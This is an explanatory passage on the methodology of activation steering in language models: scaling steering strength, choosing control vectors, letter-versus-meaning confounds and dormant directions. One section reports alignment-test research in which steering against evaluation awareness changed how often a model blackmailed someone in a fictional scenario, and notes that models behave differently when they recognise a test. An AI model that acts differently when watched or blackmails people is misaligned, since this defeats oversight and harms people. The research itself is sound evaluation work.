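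More data would not help much, because the averages are already stable. The individual differences point in different directions, so the average may represent few of them well. The cosine between a typical difference and the average is roughly the length of the average divided by the length of the difference. This is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and 0.25 or less for the least steerable. Both are far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but at a cosine of 0.25, only about 6 per cent of a typical difference's squared length lies along the steering vector.

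Among the 36 behaviours, those whose individual differences agreed more closely with their average tended to show larger effects and fewer reversals. The same was true of behaviours with a wider gap between the positive and negative activations along the steering vector. As with probes, gaps measured on the training activations are inflated. Comparing gaps across behaviours is safer because every behaviour had the same number of examples.

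These are correlations in one 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions. They fit Braun's explanation that many behaviours do not have one direction that is the same for every input. They would also fit a behaviour that has a consistent direction but whose training pairs differ in many irrelevant ways.

### Does steering work better in larger models?

Comparing steering strength across models requires a common unit. Researchers usually report only the coefficient α, but the same α can be a small push in one model and a large one in another.

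In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) added steering vectors to activations on neutral prompts in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Each vector was a difference of means, such as the average activation for sentences about Paris minus a neutral average.

The first experiment followed a typical procedure, adding the raw vector at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient and measuring success by the probability of the target word. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with model size, as if steerability emerged with scale. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. By the earlier formula, a coefficient of 1 turned activations by 7 degrees in one model and 15 degrees in another.

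The corrected procedure set the length of the added vector to a chosen fraction c of the activation's length. It used 24 concepts, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions, some for choosing c and the layer and others for measuring the effect. The effect was now measured as the change in the target's log-probability relative to a control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo.

Steering had a significant effect in every model, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Steering also worked in the five tested models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, though the search for the best layer and strength was coarser for those models.

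Testing at a fixed strength can make steering look less effective than it is. At c = 1 and two thirds of the way through the layers, the share of concepts that passed all the tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. When the layer and strength were chosen on held-out concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. A strength of c = 1 turns the activation by 45 degrees, and Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then declined.

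The audit shows that the original trend depends on how one measures it, but not that steerability is unrelated to size. The five models span more than four doublings in size, so the upper end of the interval would mean a total increase of about 3.3 in log-probability. They were also trained separately and may differ in more than size.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent growth required a combination of uncalibrated units, measure and operating point, and that correcting any one of them removed it. When they kept the better measure of success but went back to raw vectors and a fixed layer, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, so the trend was already not significant. Correcting the strength and the layer as well did not bring the slope closer to zero.

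Scaling by activation length is a clear improvement, but it does not make strengths fully comparable. A large mean or a few extreme coordinates can make up much of an activation's length without contributing to its variation. In the earlier example, with one coordinate fixed at 64 and 4,095 ordinary ones, an activation has length 90.5. A push of c = 0.1 along an ordinary direction is then 9 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 without the large coordinate. Reporting the push in standard deviations of the activations along the steering vector would show this difference.

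## Which control vectors show that a steering effect is specific

If adding a vector for honesty makes a model more honest, it may have acted through honesty or through something broader, such as a formal style or a preference for one answer letter. Researchers usually check this by adding a random vector of the same length and showing that it has less effect. This controls for the side effects of adding any vector of that size, but in high dimensions it is very easy to find a vector with a larger effect than a random one.

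### Why a random vector is easy to beat

Suppose activations vary almost entirely within r = 50 of d = 4,096 directions. Several studies have measured similarly low effective dimensions. A uniformly random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all 4,096 directions, so only r/d = 50/4,096, or 1.2 per cent, of that squared length lies within those 50.

By contrast, the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts lies mostly along the directions where activations vary most, even if the sets are meaningless, because the noise in the averages lies mostly along those directions, as with the difference-of-means probe. If the 50 directions contain 95 per cent of the variance, we should expect them to contain about 95 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

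Suppose a behaviour changes in proportion to how far the activation moves along one direction g, which lies in the span of the 50 directions, and a steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with g. If the 50 directions have equal variance, an arbitrary difference between two sets of texts typically has a cosine of about 1/√50 = 0.14 with g, positive or negative, so it has nearly half the effect of the steering vector. A uniformly random vector typically has a cosine of 1/64, and so a twentieth of the steering vector's effect. The steering vector's effect is therefore 19 times the standard deviation of the effects of uniformly random vectors, but only 2.1 times the standard deviation for arbitrary differences between texts.

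### What each control rules out

Five common types of control vector are listed here from weakest to strongest. All should have the same length as the steering vector.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw d independent Gaussian numbers | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Covariance-matched random | Draw from a Gaussian distribution with the activations' covariance | Any push along high-variance directions has the effect |
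| Shuffled labels | Assign the texts to the two sides at random and repeat the whole procedure | The procedure gives an effective vector even from meaningless labels |
| Unrelated contrast | Use the same recipe on texts that differ in something irrelevant | Any consistent difference in meaning has the effect |
| Competing target | Use the same recipe for a rival concept | The effect comes from what the concept shares with its rivals |

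Random vectors matched to the activations' covariance and vectors computed from shuffled labels are often nearly the same control. An average over many texts is close to Gaussian, so the difference between two shuffled averages is close to a Gaussian draw with the activations' covariance. Shuffling is a stricter control when the texts come in pairs and the labels are swapped within randomly chosen pairs. The resulting vector then reflects only variation within pairs, such as a change of answer letter, and not differences of topic between pairs.

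The order isn't strict, because the quality of an unrelated contrast depends on the texts chosen for it. A contrast about shelves, for example, might miss a confound that shuffling would catch, such as the answer letter. A competing target is the strongest control because it can match the real target in format, topic and the presence of an instruction. It also requires the most from the researcher, who has to choose the competing targets.

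### How many control vectors are enough

If a steering vector is no different from its controls, each vector is equally likely to have the largest effect. With five controls, the steering vector has the largest effect one time in six by chance, so the p-value from this comparison cannot be below 1/6. It takes 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

Testing each vector on thousands of questions measures that vector's effect more precisely, but does not help us estimate how much the effect varies from one random vector to another. We could assume that the effects follow a bell curve and estimate its width, but an estimate from five vectors is typically off by about a third.

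Tuning can also make the comparison unfair. Researchers often try many layers and strengths, keep the combination that works best for the steering vector, and test the random vectors only at that combination. For a fair comparison, they would run the same search for every control vector.

### Studies where random vectors did little

In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether steering with language vectors improves answers to questions about culture. Each vector was the average activation for sentences in one language minus the average for other languages. In Qwen2.5-72B, random vectors had effects near zero, while the language vectors' effects varied more and included some large losses. The average gain was below half a percentage point in every configuration.

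Al Ghussin and colleagues averaged each random effect over four draws, which weakens this as evidence of a difference. The average of four independent values has half the standard deviation of a single value, so the random effects would vary less than the language effects even if single vectors of both kinds varied equally.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a larger effect in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Adding a vector for using analogies raised a quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. Subtracting the vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered a separate analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. The paper concludes that the effect is intrinsic to the direction. The random control rules out a general effect of disturbing the model, but it can't distinguish a vector for analogies from one for explanations in general. A vector for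 giving concrete examples would be a better test.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved the judged score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. In the example with 50 high-variance directions, the part of a random vector this long that lies within those directions is 83 per cent as long as an ordinary steering vector lying entirely within them. This makes it a much stronger control than a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. But the study used only one random seed.

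### Studies where random vectors did a lot

Kirtane and Huang studied mathematics questions in twelve languages in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026). The prompt contained worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They added a vector for the question's language, choosing its layer, strength and position separately for each language. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems:

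| Vector added | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01% | – |
| Most distant language | 62.10% | 1.09 |
| Random, average of three draws | 62.43% | 1.42 |
| Closest other language | 63.59% | 2.58 |
| The question's own language | 65.87% | 4.86 |

Random vectors produced 29 per cent of the gain. The scores imply only 84 questions per language, so part of this gain, like the others, may be noise. The vectors for other languages are a more useful comparison. The vector for the closest language gave about half of the full gain, while the vector for the most distant language did no better than a random one. This pattern suggests that the vectors carry information about particular languages. The results for individual languages are less orderly, since German did slightly better with the French vector than with its own and Spanish did best with no vector.

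The largest random effects come from *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues asked three models whether each of 624 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. They measured F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. At a fixed threshold, a vector made from statements about pneumonia raised MedGemma's F1 from 0.58 to 0.87. A vector made from "yes" and "no" phrases that didn't mention disease also raised it to 0.87.

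The reason is that 390 of the 624 images came from patients with pneumonia. Answering "yes" to every image would give an F1 of

2 × 390 / (2 × 390 + 234) = 0.77

A vector can raise a low F1 a lot just by making the model more likely to say yes. When Farina and colleagues chose the best threshold for each condition on separate images, MedGemma scored 0.89 without steering and 0.89 to 0.90 with it.

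They also tried 20 random vectors for each model and type of steering. In CheXOne, another of the models, all three steering vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones. This negative result is convincing because the researchers had picked the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength for the steering vectors but had done no such search for the random ones.

The third model, NV-Reason, improved even after calibration, from 0.77 to 0.86 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.87 with a vector made from X-ray images. The "yes" and "no" vector reached only 0.80, which suggests that the disease vectors did more than shift the answer. But the starting score of 0.769 is exactly what the model would get by calling every image pneumonia, which left plenty of room to improve. The random-vector comparison used the fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how often a random vector would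 have improved the calibrated score.

Random directions can also work well if the strength is allowed to depend on the input. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant α with a dot product between the activation and a learned vector, so the strength varies by token and layer. On several of the paper's eleven tasks, this made it possible to steer with random directions, though generally less well than with directions from probes. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the method learns about 131,000 numbers to set the strengths. Much of the information about the task can be in those numbers instead of in the direction, so success with this kind of steering is weaker evidence that the direction represents the concept.

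### A vector that mostly followed the answer letter

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues extracted steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action in some setting is taboo, normal or expected. During extraction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector that steers from "taboo" towards "expected" might be steering towards the meaning "expected" or towards the letter C.

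To separate a vector's effect on the letters from its effect on their meanings, Gao and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. They measured how much the target's log-likelihood changed from the starting point, first with the original letter as the target and then with the letter that now had the original meaning. The figures are averages over four models, after subtracting the average effect of five random vectors of equal length.

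| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect following the letters | Effect following the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

We can use all six arrangements to estimate how much the letters and the meanings each contribute to the effect. Suppose the vector adds a fixed amount to the score of each letter and each meaning. Averaging the letter column over the six arrangements then cancels out the meanings, and averaging the meaning column cancels out the letters. The averages, 3.60 for letters and 1.02 for meanings, add up to 4.62, almost exactly the original effect of 4.63, so this simple account fits well. On these questions, about 78 per cent of the vector's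 effect came from the letters and 22 per cent from the meanings.

The random control could not have revealed this, because a random vector does not consistently push the model toward either the letter or the meaning. Someone who tested only the original arrangement would have found an effect far above the random baseline and attributed it to social norms.

The letter effect was also concentrated in a small part of the vector. The part along a few directions that strongly influence the choice between letters had 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. But the result depends on the task. On a data set of logical inferences, the letter effect was larger overall, though not in Qwen. On another data set, about social norms, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

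### Unrelated contrasts in an alignment test

A test measures a model's behaviour poorly if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have tried to correct for this by using a steering vector to make the model less likely to recognise tests, then measuring its behaviour again. The correction is valid only if the vector doesn't affect the behaviour in other ways.

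*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which one such vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention less often that it was being tested. Random control vectors had much smaller effects. This shows that the vector did more than disturb the model in a general way, but it doesn't show whether other meaningful vectors would have had the same effect.

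Joseph Bloom's Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute examined that possibility in 2026 in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The team applied the method to GLM-5, a large language model with public weights, in a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to an AI-generated news summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team also made control vectors from sentences unrelated to tests. One pair of sentences differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf.

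The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for being tested did. Adding the bookshelf vector usually made the model say that it was in a test and refrain from blackmail, while subtracting it usually led to blackmail. An effect that reverses with the vector's sign is therefore not good evidence that the vector has the meaning its name suggests, although *From Geometry to Behavior* treated it as such evidence. If the response is roughly linear, any vector that partly overlaps the relevant direction will have opposite effects when added and subtracted.

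The geometry makes such results less surprising. In the earlier example, an arbitrary difference between texts typically had nearly half the effect of the steering vector, and some would have more. The GLM-5 team also added vectors at all layers at once, so each vector had more chances to affect the behaviour. Both are possible explanations for the bookshelf result, but nobody has shown that either is correct.

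A control has to show how large the effect can be without the ingredient of interest, and it does not have to be neutral to do that. If an unrelated vector, such as one for bookshelves, has a large effect, the experimenter needs to know. Smith's suggestion that laboratories rely less on unrelated vectors because they are not neutral therefore seems backwards. The better response is to use many unrelated contrasts and check whether the vector that represents being tested has an unusual effect among them. The team still thought that the original experiments probably revealed a real change in behaviour under test, but wanted more evidence before relying on them.

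### Vectors for competing targets

A steering vector that has a stronger effect than vectors from every unrelated contrast may still steer toward a whole category rather than the specific member it is named for. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), Xu and Sun tested this with Kantian ethics, which evaluates an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which evaluates it by the welfare it produces. They built a vector for each theory by averaging the difference between activations after an instruction to apply that theory and activations after a neutral instruction. They added the vectors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model scored every response from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

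Asking for one ethical theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, changing the gap between them by 0.75 to 1. But the Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed both scores in nearly the same way, and sometimes produced identical responses.

Xu and Sun used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore. They chose a margin of 1/12 in advance. In the main experiment, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound was below two thirds of that margin for every model, extraction method and positive strength. This is better evidence that the vectors are interchangeable than failing to find a difference would be.

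The angles explain much of the result. Write the two vectors as

Kantian = s + d  and  utilitarian = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. The separating part had only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the vectors. The shared part pointed in a similar direction to the vector for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. Both vectors therefore mostly represented the request to apply a theory, and contained little about which one.

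Steering in the main experiment was weak, so vectors could have looked interchangeable just because none had much effect. The largest strength was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' natural length, and on the held-out dilemmas no vector met the researchers' standard for usefulness, which included beating random vectors. Xu and Sun therefore also tried the natural length and twice that length. The vectors then had larger effects but still mostly moved the scores the same way.

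The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so some steering vectors can pass the test. At twice their natural length, the tone vectors had clearly different effects in all three models, and the separation between them was 25% to 40% of what instructions in the prompt produced.

Random vectors shifted the scores here too. At the same length as the ethical vectors, they lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian score, which looked like steering towards Kantian ethics. Comparing each vector with an unsteered response would include this effect in the result, but averaging the comparison over the utilitarian and Kantian targets largely removes it.

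One remedy is to steer along d alone. At its natural length, d produced about a tenth of the separation that prompting did, no more than a random vector as long as the full ethical vectors. Stronger steering along d raised this to between a quarter and four tenths before the quality of the responses fell too far, while random vectors of similar length reached at most an eighth. A direction that separates the two theories therefore exists, but in steering vectors made the usual way, the component along it is much smaller than the part the vectors share.

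Similarly, a comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* suggests that the vectors for being graded by a human and by a machine resemble each other because both mainly represent the presence of a grader. If so, the difference between the two vectors would represent what distinguishes a human grader from a machine.

### Directions the model does not normally use

A vector can have a very specific effect without showing how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, describes one way this can happen in subspace patching. This method replaces an activation's component along one direction with its value from another input and leaves everything else unchanged.

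A network with three neurons illustrates the problem. For an input x, the neurons have the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron does all the work. The first varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), copying from an input of 3 to an input of 1. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (2, 0, 2). The part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0), so the patched activation is (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. But the third neuron, the one the network really uses, has not changed. The patch took information from the unused first neuron and changed the output through the dormant second neuron, so the result does not show that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0).

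This can happen in many ways in high dimensions. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on its output, though a property of the input may still be easy to read from them. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one such MLP that changed the model's choice of name in sentences about who gave something to whom. Patching the entire MLP had little effect on that choice, and removing the part of the direction that lies in dimensions with no effect on the MLP's output eliminated most of its effect.

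Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that intuitive and correct explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches.

It is easy to construct a case that supports their first argument. Let a network have two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

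h = (x + y, x − y)

The output is the first neuron. Increasing x by 1 adds (1, 1) to the activation, so (1, 1) is the correct direction for x. But suppose we test the network only on inputs where y = −x. The first neuron is then always zero and looks dormant, while the second varies but does not affect the output, so the correct direction looks like an illusion. If we patch along it from x = 3, y = −3 into x = 1, y = −1, the output becomes 2, which is what the network computes for x = 3 and y = −1.

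Testing a wider range of inputs distinguishes the two networks. The first neuron in the second network becomes active when x and y vary independently, while the dormant neuron in the first network stays at zero for every input. The reply therefore shows that finding a dormant component in a narrow data set isn't enough to reject an explanation, but it doesn't solve the problem that the three-neuron network illustrates.

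The problem is simpler for steering, because a steering vector can push activations directly along a dormant direction without an unused part to supply information. A difference of averages is partly protected, because a direction along which activations never vary contributes nothing to it, but a vector found by optimising the model's output lacks this protection.

None of the five controls can detect that a direction is dormant, because a dormant direction may affect one behaviour without affecting competing behaviours. To find out whether the model normally uses a direction, we have to check whether activations vary along it on ordinary inputs and whether removing that variation changes the behaviour.
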